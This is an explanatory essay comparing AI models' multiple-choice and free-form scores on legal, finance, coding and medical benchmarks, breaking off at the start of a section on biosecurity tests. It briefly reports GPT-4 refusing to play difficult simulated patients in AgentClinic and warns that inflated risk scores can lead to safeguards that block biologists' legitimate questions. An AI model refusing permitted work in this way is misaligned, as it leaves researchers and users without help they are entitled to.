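For LEXam's open questions, three language models compared each answer with the professor's and gave it a mark from 0 to 1. The lowest of the three marks counted, a rule that Fan and colleagues checked against legal experts. GPT-5 did best, with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. The table compares essay and multiple-choice scores for some of the models:

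| Model | Essays (out of 100) | 4 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4% | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3 | 28.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.3 | 29.9% | 14.9% |
| Phi-4 | 38.5 | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 24.0% | 12.4% |

Subtracting the essay score from the four-option score would give GPT-5 a format gap of about −8 points and Llama 3.1 8B a gap of +14. The results would be even stranger with 16 options, where the best score was GPT-5.2's 52.5%, because 13 models scored higher than that on the essays, including the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

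These differences mean little because essays earn partial credit. An essay that covers 70% of the professor's points gets about 70, but a multiple-choice answer that gets four of five statements right gets nothing unless the listed options happen to reveal the mistake. If LEXam gave credit for each statement, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with 32 options would rise from 36% to about 81%, by the calculation above.

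Essay scores also depend on how the graders' marks are combined. GPT-5 would have scored between 76 and 78 with any one of the three graders, but taking the lowest mark for each answer reduced its score to 70.2.

The questions also differ in subject matter. About 92% of the multiple-choice questions concern Swiss law, compared with 63% of the open ones, and models do worse on Swiss law than on international law. The multiple-choice sets are also hard to compare with each other. Llama 3.3 70B scored barely above chance with four options but far above it with 16, which can't be a simple effect of the number of options.

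The bar exam studies avoided these problems by ranking GPT-4 against people in each format, but LEXam's essays have no usable human score. Fan and colleagues tried to get one but decided the comparison would be unfair, because students write briefly under time pressure and the grading prompt was designed for models' answers. On 30 of the four-option questions, a bachelor's student in law scored 60% and a jurist with doctoral-level training scored 80%. Two people and 30 questions are too few to establish how the best models compare with lawyers.

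No study seems to have given models the same legal questions both with options and as essays. Researchers could do this with LEXam by writing true and false statements about its open questions and marking both versions point by point.

### What an essay has to supply

One of LEXam's open questions shows how much answer options can help. Two people living in Switzerland, A and B, sign a contract with C, who lives in France. The contract sends disputes to "arbitration in Switzerland" or to the French courts. If B starts arbitration against A, does Switzerland's Private International Law Act determine whether the arbitration clause is valid?

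To answer as the professor did, a student has to:

1. see that the question is whether the Act applies at all, and not which law governs the contract
2. find Article 176, under which the arbitration must have its seat in Switzerland and at least one party must live abroad
3. notice that the contract names a country but no particular place as the seat
4. know that the Swiss Federal Tribunal looked at the parties to the dispute, not everyone who signed the contract
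5. conclude that the Act doesn't apply, because A and B both live in Switzerland.

Fan and colleagues print one model's answer, which went wrong at the start. The model discussed which law governs the clause, cited Article 193, concluded that the Act applied, and scored 0.2 out of 1. If the question had instead asked whether the statement "Under Article 176, what matters is where the parties to the dispute live" was true, the model would have been given the issue and the rule and would only have had to judge the statement. It could have got full marks by guessing yes or no.

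Here the wrong reasoning leads to a conclusion that is now correct. Since 2021, Switzerland's revised Article 176 has counted everyone who signed the arbitration agreement, including C. A grader using the old reference answer would mark down a student who applied the current law correctly.

Fan and colleagues found six common kinds of error in the models' essays:

- flawed legal reasoning
- citing the wrong laws or court decisions, or ones that don't exist
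- answering a different question from the one asked
- misstating what a law says
- confident conclusions with little legal analysis behind them
- poor German or a mixture of languages, mainly in smaller models

A multiple-choice score can hide most of these errors. A model may invent a court decision while working out its answer and still pick the right option, but a lawyer who cited that decision in a court filing could face sanctions.

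### The CFA exam in finance

The exam for Chartered Financial Analysts, a qualification for investment professionals, also combines the two formats at its third and final level. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, gave 23 models a mock version with 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions. Both GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader marked the essays. Five of the stronger models scored as follows:

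| Model | Multiple choice | Essays, marked by GPT-4.1 | Essays, marked by the human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| o4-mini | 75.0% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | 71.8% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.3% | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 63.1% | 62.4% |

Two of these models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, did better on the essays whichever grader marked them. As in LEXam, the essay questions differed from the multiple-choice ones and allowed partial credit, so the higher scores don't mean that options made the exam harder.

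The essays separated the models much more clearly. The best and worst models in the table differ by only three multiple-choice questions, but by 21 points in the human grader's essay scores. Across all the models, reasoning models led the others by about 4 points on multiple choice and 13 on the essays. CFA questions have three options, so blind guessing would shrink a 13-point lead to about 9, which is still more than twice the lead observed on multiple choice.

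Prompting also affected the two formats differently. When Shetty and colleagues asked models to design their own method of reasoning before answering, average multiple-choice accuracy rose from 62% to 69%, but the average essay score fell from 57% to 46%. A bank that chose its prompts by multiple-choice score would have picked one that made the models' written analysis worse.

The exact essay scores are less reliable than these contrasts. The human grader's scores were on average 5.6 points higher than GPT-4.1's, and 14 points higher on the essays GPT-4.1 had written. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), a later study with mock questions from the same company, used o4-mini to grade the essays and warns that such graders can favour long answers over precise ones.

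## Choosing correct code and writing it

Answer options matter much less in coding than in medicine or law, because developers mostly evaluate coding in free form. They do so because a computer can grade a program by running it on tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs.

Evidence from tests that include both formats is mixed. OpenAI used to test its models on 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 programming problems based on its interviews for research engineers. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 scored 80% on the multiple-choice questions and 79% on the programming problems. In April 2025, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that both new models solved nearly all the programming problems, while multiple-choice scores had hardly changed since o1. The two sets cover different material, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of format. Some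 of the multiple-choice questions may also have faulty reference answers, which would explain why models of different strength had similar scores on that set.

### Writing a fix and choosing one

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of software jobs that freelancers were paid to do. In one part, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write the fix. OpenAI grades the fix with tests that operate the application through a web browser. In the other part, the model also sees several proposed solutions from the original discussion and has to pick the best one. Its choice is correct only if it matches the recorded answer.

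| Model | Writing the fix | Choosing a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 20% | 44% |
| Deep research (OpenAI's research agent) | about 46% | about 51% |

Guessing could explain most of GPT-4.5's 24-point difference, though the difference looks similar to the gaps in medicine. With four proposals per task (an illustrative number), the guessing model would raise GPT-4.5's 20% to 40% and deep research's 46% to about 60%, well above the 51% deep research scored. These results therefore give little sign that the proposals helped either model much more than blind guessing would.

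The two parts are only loosely comparable. OpenAI reports a total for each kind of task, not results for the same bug in both forms. A written fix fails if it breaks a single test, while a model choosing a proposal doesn't have to write working code. But only one proposal earns credit, even if another might also have worked.

Choosing also takes some of the same skill as writing, because the model has to work out what causes the bug. OpenAI adds up the fees for the tasks each model gets right. GPT-4.5 earned $41,625 by writing fixes and $144,500 by choosing proposals. The smaller o4-mini earned more by writing ($56,375) but at most $14,250 by choosing. OpenAI explains that o4-mini often misidentified the cause of the bug and so picked a proposal that didn't fully solve it.

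That can hardly be the whole explanation. If o4-mini's correct choices paid about as much on average as GPT-4.5's, $14,250 means it got about 4% of the tasks right. Picking at random would do better unless each task had more than 20 proposals. Perhaps o4-mini often failed to submit a valid choice.

OpenAI's later announcements give scores only for writing. The *GPT-5 System Card* uses a version of the tasks that OpenAI revised in July 2025, so comparisons with the early scores are unreliable. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the new model solves 81.4% of the writing tasks, up from 74.6% for GPT-5.2. The new score is far above any of the early scores for choosing, but without new scores for choosing, nobody can tell whether choosing is still easier than writing.

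### When the correct program is on the list

*CodeMMLU* (Manh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison by turning HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that models normally answer by writing code, into multiple-choice questions. HumanEval's own solution became the correct option. Language models wrote the distractors, and Manh and colleagues kept only those that ran but passed fewer than half of the problem's tests. They put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn, and the last column of the table averages the four results.

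| Model | Writing the program | Correct option at A | At B | At C | At D | Average when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 40% | 0% | 90% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| CodeLlama 13B Instruct | 51% | 2% | 68% | 73% | 30% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 56% | 1% | 82% | 75% | 56% | 54% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 72% | 6% | 91% | 75% | 46% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 23% | 74% | 72% | 63% | 58% |

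The ten models in this comparison averaged 48.7% when writing code and 45.4% when choosing it, so the format gap was about −3 points. The guessing model predicts 61.5% with options, which makes the excess E about −16. The options therefore seem to have lowered scores. Success on a problem in one format was also a poor guide to success on the same problem in the other.

Most of the reversal comes from position A. On average, the models picked the correct program only 9% of the time when it came first, but 58% of the time when it came second, third or fourth. The 58% is higher than their 48.7% at writing, but a model that never picks A is choosing among three options, and guessing would then raise 48.7% to about 66%. Still, much of what looks like a failure to recognise correct code is a tendency to avoid answering A. CodeLlama 7B Python nearly always answered B, and its average of 26% is close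 to chance, although it could write correct programs for 40% of the problems.

Manh and colleagues suspect that HumanEval overstates what models understand, because its problems and solutions have been online for years and a model may reproduce what it has memorised. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the memorised solution was one of the four options, so a model that had memorised it should have found it easier to pick out.

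Code does have features that can make recognition harder than writing. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A model writing Python can answer with the built-in function `max(numbers)`. A model that has to choose might see four programs that go through the list and keep a running answer:

- (A) Start from 0 and replace it with any larger number.
- (B) Start from the first number and replace it with any larger number.
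- (C) Do the same as B, but stop before the last number.
- (D) Do the same as B, but replace it with any smaller number.

B is correct. A fails only when every number is negative, and C fails only when the largest number comes last. To rule them out, the model has to think of such inputs itself and trace how code written in someone else's style handles them. When it writes the program instead, it can use whatever approach it knows best, because the tests accept any correct program.

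Checking the options is also less conclusive than it was for the equation x³ − x = 13.125, where substituting 2.5 settled the question. Option C gives the right answer for the list 3, 9, 4, but a program has to work on every input, so this test is only weak evidence that C is correct.

Some of CodeMMLU's other results suggest that its grading was unreliable. A program looked for the chosen letter in a few fixed patterns and counted the question as unanswered if none matched. On questions about programming syntax, GPT-4o scored 51%, below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's 62%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53%, below the older Claude 3 Sonnet's 67%. It seems unlikely that the newer models were worse at syntax. Manh and colleagues blame some low scores on models reasoning too much about simple questions, but longer answers may also have been less likely to match the patterns. The paper also lists identical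 scores for GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model in all four columns, which looks like a copying error.

### Reading and writing specifications

In *SpecEval*, another test of code comprehension, models wrote and chose descriptions of programs instead of the programs themselves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) gave six models 204 short Java programs and asked about their formal specifications, which are precise, software-checkable statements of what a program does. For a program that returns the larger of a and b, "the result is at least a" is correct but weak, while "the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them" is complete.

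The models had to judge whether one statement was correct, select the strongest correct statement from four, fill in a missing part of a statement, and generate all the statements for a program from scratch. Ma and colleagues scored the generated statements by the share that were correct and by the share of the experts' reference statements that the model found.

| Model | Judging | Selecting | Filling in | Generated statements that were correct | Reference statements found |
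|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 90% | 41% | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 68% | 34% | 73% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 57% | 61% | 30% | 62% | 17% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 44% | 40% | 29% | 64% | 14% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 58% | 31% | 21% | 55% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 31% | 11% | 30% | 4% |

Ma and colleagues rank judging as the easiest task, followed by selecting, then generating, with filling in the hardest. They explain that judging and selecting only require a model to read specifications, while generating lets it write them freely. To fill in a gap, a model must understand a demanding statement that someone else wrote and supply the exact missing piece.

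The explanation is sensible, but the ranking depends on whether the scores are adjusted for guessing. Blind guessing gets 50% at judging and 25% at selecting. When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4 Turbo reached 63% at judging and 86% at selecting, and selecting was easier than judging for every model except CodeLlama. Seeing four similar statements together probably helps, because their differences indicate what to check.

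Generating looks easier than filling in only if weak statements count. A model can write "the result is at least a" for many programs and be right every time without describing any of them fully. When scored by how many of the reference statements they found, all six models did worse at generating than at filling in. On this measure, GPT-4 Turbo does best at selecting, followed by judging, filling in and generating, so its score falls as it has to produce more of the answer itself. This agrees with the medical and scientific results but contradicts CodeMMLU. One likely reason is that models train on enormous amounts of Python but see few formal specifications, so they have no stock of familiar answers to write down.

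These models are now mostly outdated, and newer ones can be much better at reading code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) showed models a Python program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the program would produce that output. The wrong outputs came from running the same program on a different input, so they looked plausible. CodeLlama 13B, from the family that did badly on CodeMMLU, got 51% right, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and Phi-4 got 73% to 74%, and GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model, got 96%.

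A current reasoning model would therefore probably be much better at telling CodeMMLU's options apart. But Mächtle and colleagues tested only how well models judge code. No study from 2026 seems to have tested the newest models on both writing and choosing solutions to the same programming problems, so how the two compare today remains unknown.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

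Free-form coding scores depend on the tests, which can be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Engineers found serious faults in 34.1% of its 731 public tasks, and a separate review with AI agents found them in 27.4%. Some tests required details missing from the task description, so working programs failed. Others checked so little that an incomplete program could pass.

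The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are faulty, as OpenAI estimates, those models must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. So the faults can raise a score as well as lower it, and correcting them wouldn't necessarily increase it.

Even good tests mostly check whether code works. A shared software project's maintainers, who review each proposed change (a pull request) before merging it, also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions.

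METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The model's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't properly do what the task asked. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the whole task.

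All four were rejected, but a sample this small is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 53%. The judgements were also made by METR staff rather than the maintainers.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed both problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues reported in Python projects, where models normally earn credit by passing tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

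The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although every one of them had already been good enough to merge. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was 24.2 points lower than the test score on average. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, those two differences imply the following averages:

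| Measure | Average for the five models |
|---|---|
| Changes that passed the tests | 57.6% |
| Changes that maintainers accepted | 22.7% |
| Accepted, after dividing by 0.68 | 33.4% |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the models' test-passing changes, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%. The adjusted gap would then range from about 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

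The maintainers rejected many changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected some for more basic reasons, because the code didn't solve the reported problem or solved it but broke something else. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been a fault in every passing submission in the 2025 study.

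METR's test was harsh on the models in one way, because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually get comments on a change and revise it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. But the result means that a model that passes 60% of a benchmark's tests shouldn't be expected to resolve 60% of a project's problems without further help.

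According to Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a commentary on METR's study, the length of task at which models succeed half the time falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success means acceptance by a maintainer. There is weaker evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

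FrontierCode, which the software company Cognition published in June 2026, applies a similar standard to more recent models. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped build it, spending over 40 hours per task turning their judgement into specific criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) treats this low score as a better guide for software teams than the ranking of the models, but points out that written criteria make the maintainers' judgements more consistent without making them objective.

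The 13.4% figure can't be compared directly with METR's because it covers only the hardest tasks and doesn't separate code that didn't work from working code that a maintainer would reject. Hyrax takes it to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of the model's changes. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged, so a human developer might have had some of those 86.6% rejected too.

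## From medical exam questions to conversations with patients

A medical exam question gives the patient's relevant symptoms, history and test results in a paragraph, which remains even if the answer options are removed. In a consultation, a doctor has to ask for this information, decide when there is enough to make a diagnosis, and explain the conclusion to someone who may know no medicine. Researchers have tested language models on these extra steps, and one group used the same cases throughout, so they could measure how much each change lowered accuracy.

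### One set of cases in four formats

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, a test that turns written cases into simulated consultations. It has 2,000 cases, 1,800 from MedQA-USMLE and 200 on skin diseases. One language model plays the patient, using the case description to answer questions in everyday language. The model under test plays the doctor and asks questions until it reaches a diagnosis. A third model decides whether that diagnosis and the reference answer name the same disease. The researchers also tested the models on the original written cases, and ran both the conversations and the written cases with and without four answer options.

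| Model | Written case, with options | Written case, no options | Conversation, with options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 37.5% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B, version 2 | 63.7% | 22.2% | 42.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.5% | 16.9% | 31.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4's score fell 55.6 points between the first column and the last. Removing the answer options first lowered the score by 33.4 points, and switching to a conversation lowered it by another 22.2. In the opposite order, the conversation lowered it by 19.3 points and removing the options by 36.3. Removing the options therefore accounts for 60% to 65% of the drop, depending on the order. It also lowered the other three models' scores more than the conversation did, in either order.

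Blind guessing explains part of this gap, as it did in the other medical tests. On the written cases, it would raise GPT-4's 48.6% by about 13 points, which leaves about 21 of the 33 points unexplained. Unclear cases explain some of the rest. Medical experts found that some of the publicly available skin cases had several possible diagnoses without the options, and the models scored higher on the cases with only one. But dermatologists scored 86% on the skin cases with options and 87% without, so specialists could usually find the intended answer without them.

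The answer options also hide how badly a consultation went. When GPT-4 had only the patient's opening complaint and asked no questions, it still scored 52.0% with options, but 13.3% without them. Asking follow-up questions raised its score by about a fifth with options and doubled it without them. Someone who tested the model only with options would greatly underestimate how much asking questions matters.

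Progress on exam questions may not carry over to conversation either. Version 2 of Mistral 7B scored 19.6 points higher than version 1 on written cases with answer options, but only 4.8 points higher without them. In conversations without options, it scored 1.5 points lower.

### What the models failed to find out

Johri and colleagues suspected that models have trouble combining facts scattered across a long conversation. To test this, they had a language model condense each conversation into a single paragraph, like an exam case, and asked the models for a diagnosis based on that paragraph. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 4.2 points with answer options and by 0.8 points without them, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. The summaries contained only what the patient had said, so most of the 22-point loss in free form probably came from facts the patient never revealed.

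Dermatologists who read 45 of GPT-4's conversations about skin diseases judged that it had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of them. Only 53% of the conversations contained enough information to single out one most likely diagnosis, so GPT-4 often stopped asking questions too early. With 45 conversations, the margins of error for these percentages are about 13 to 15 points. GPT-3.5 scored 31% on both measures.

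The design of the test made some facts hard to get. The instructions told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, but exam cases also include physical examination findings and test results. In one published example, a man has blisters that break only under firm pressure, which a doctor would discover by touching them. The simulated patient could also be unreliable when a question went beyond the case description. The 22 points therefore reflect the limits of this kind of interview as well as the model's skill at interviewing.

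*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the experiment with neurosurgery board questions and added a structured way to get objective clinical data. Accuracy again fell when the cases became conversations.

### Consultations with tests to order

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) gave the simulated doctor a source of information besides the patient. This "measurement agent" is a language model that holds the examination findings and test results and reports them on request. GPT-4 converted the original questions into case files, which the researchers then checked by hand. The doctor had up to 20 exchanges with the patient and the measurement agent before it had to give a diagnosis, which a moderator compared with the reference answer.

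| Model playing the doctor | Cases from exam questions | Cases from hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-4 scored almost twice as high on the exam cases as in CRAFT-MD's conversations without options, although most of CRAFT-MD's cases also came from MedQA. The test results may explain much of the difference, but the two groups also selected and prepared their cases differently. AgentClinic both removes the options and stages the case as a conversation, so its scores don't show the effect of each change separately. Schmidgall and colleagues found that accuracy on the original MedQA questions only weakly predicted accuracy in the staged version, though seven models are too few to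 estimate that relationship well.

The score also depends heavily on how many exchanges the model is allowed. When the researchers cut the limit from 20 exchanges to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, a bigger difference than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 also lowered accuracy slightly. *Medmarks* (2026), a newer collection of medical benchmarks that includes AgentClinic, keeps 20 as the default.

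The choice of model to play the patient mattered less. GPT-4 scored 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. The researchers also told some simulated patients to be difficult, for example to distrust the doctor. This lowered GPT-4's score by at most 4 points, but that is weak evidence of how it would do with difficult people, because GPT-4 sometimes refused to play the part. In the tests of gender bias, it openly declined to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues.

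### Members of the public with a language model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues replaced the simulated patient with real people. *Nature Medicine* published their trial in February 2026, and the University of Oxford described it as the largest study of its kind in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

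Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek medical help. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors all agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each one.

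The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. People in the last group mostly used an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models.

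| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

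People who used the models chose the best action about as often as the control group did, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so at most 48% of the time.

Working alone, the models chose the correct action from five options 56% of the time on average, but they named a relevant condition 95% of the time without being given any options. A free-form question can be easier than a multiple-choice one if several answers count as correct.

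### Where the exchange failed

The first three rows of the table split the loss into two parts. On average, about 26 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the participant, though it could usually name one when given the whole scenario. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to explain the first loss. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage,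 a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss seems to occur when participants choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

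The comparison with the models alone is slightly unfair to the participants, because they listed fewer conditions and so had fewer chances to include a relevant one. The participants were also acting out an illness. Real patients know their own symptoms better but may be frightened or in pain, so the results could underestimate or overestimate how well real patients would do. Neither objection affects the comparison with the control group, which had the same scenarios and task.

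The trial also tested whether exam questions or simulated participants would have predicted these results. The researchers collected medical exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and the two were largely uncorrelated. Simulated participants did better than the real ones, their results varied differently, and they only weakly predicted the real participants' results. CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic rely on simulated patients, so their scores may also overstate how well models would do in conversations with the public, even though those scores are far below exam scores.

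### What newer models could change

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones know more medicine, but more knowledge would do little to change the main result. When given the full scenario, the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so perfect knowledge would add only 5 points. They had more room to improve on the course of action, which they got right in 56% of cases.

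If a newer model got the missing symptoms from users before giving advice, it might recover much of the 26-point loss. Recovering the other 34 points would require advice that people can act on, perhaps fewer and more accurate suggestions with the most urgent one clearly marked. Even experts may not use a capable model well. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

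A current model might do much better in the same trial, but neither a higher exam score nor success with simulated patients would prove it. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with real people.

### Very hard cases, solved by asking

Newer models have become much better at the part of the task that doesn't depend on an ordinary person. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SDBench from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. There are no answer options, and a diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to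 largely the same treatment as the true one.

Microsoft also built a system for this task, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 flagged a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, an early question was whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser. The patient admitted it, and a few tests confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

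In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results, also published in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%.

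Most of this success comes from the underlying models. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o got 49.3% with a simple prompt and o3 got 78.6%, and adding the panel raised o3's accuracy only to 81.9%. The panel mainly helped the system decide which tests were worth ordering. One version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% at $2,396 per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone and $2,963 for the physicians. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), the best results in 2026 came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

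An open-ended task therefore doesn't have to produce a low score. But SDBench makes information easier to get than it would be in a clinic. The gatekeeper answers accurately, in clinical language, and invents a plausible result for any test that the original case didn't include. It also has access to the diagnosis, so an invented result can be very helpful. In one published transcript, MAI-DxO ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays to check for Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder, and the gatekeeper made up results for both that fitted the disease. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The physicians who took the test used the same gatekeeper, so the easier access to information affects the 83% score more than the lead over them.

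### Comparing a model with doctors

The physicians' 36% is also a limited basis for comparison. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the original study tested only 21 generalists and did not let them use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the 2026 results, reference materials raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind, which answers the objection about textbooks. But the physicians still had no colleagues to consult, and the comparison did not include the specialist teams that would normally handle such cases.

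Measuring how much answer options contribute requires testing the same system on the same cases in both formats, as CRAFT-MD did. Even a perfect comparison with doctors would not measure this. If MAI-DxO would score 95% when given complete case descriptions with four options each, its 83% would be 12 points lower but still far ahead of the physicians. A hospital needs the comparison with physicians to decide whether the system could help its doctors, but if it has only an exam score, it needs the comparison between formats to estimate how often the system will be right.

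Neither comparison shows how the system would do with patients who forget symptoms or misunderstand questions. Microsoft plans to study this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

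## Biology tests used to judge whether a model is dangerous

Most leading AI developers publish results from tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A high score on these tests suggests that a model is dangerous. An inflated exam score can lead a hospital to trust a model too much, but an inflated score on these tests may lead a developer to add safeguards that the model doesn't need and that block biologists' legitimate questions. If the score is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection.

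OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on that model's safety testing, explains how the scores affect a release. OpenAI applies what it calls High safeguards to a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It thinks one of the novice's main obstacles is laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It therefore runs four tests of those skills and compares the model with experts:

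| Test | Format | Threshold based on experts | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
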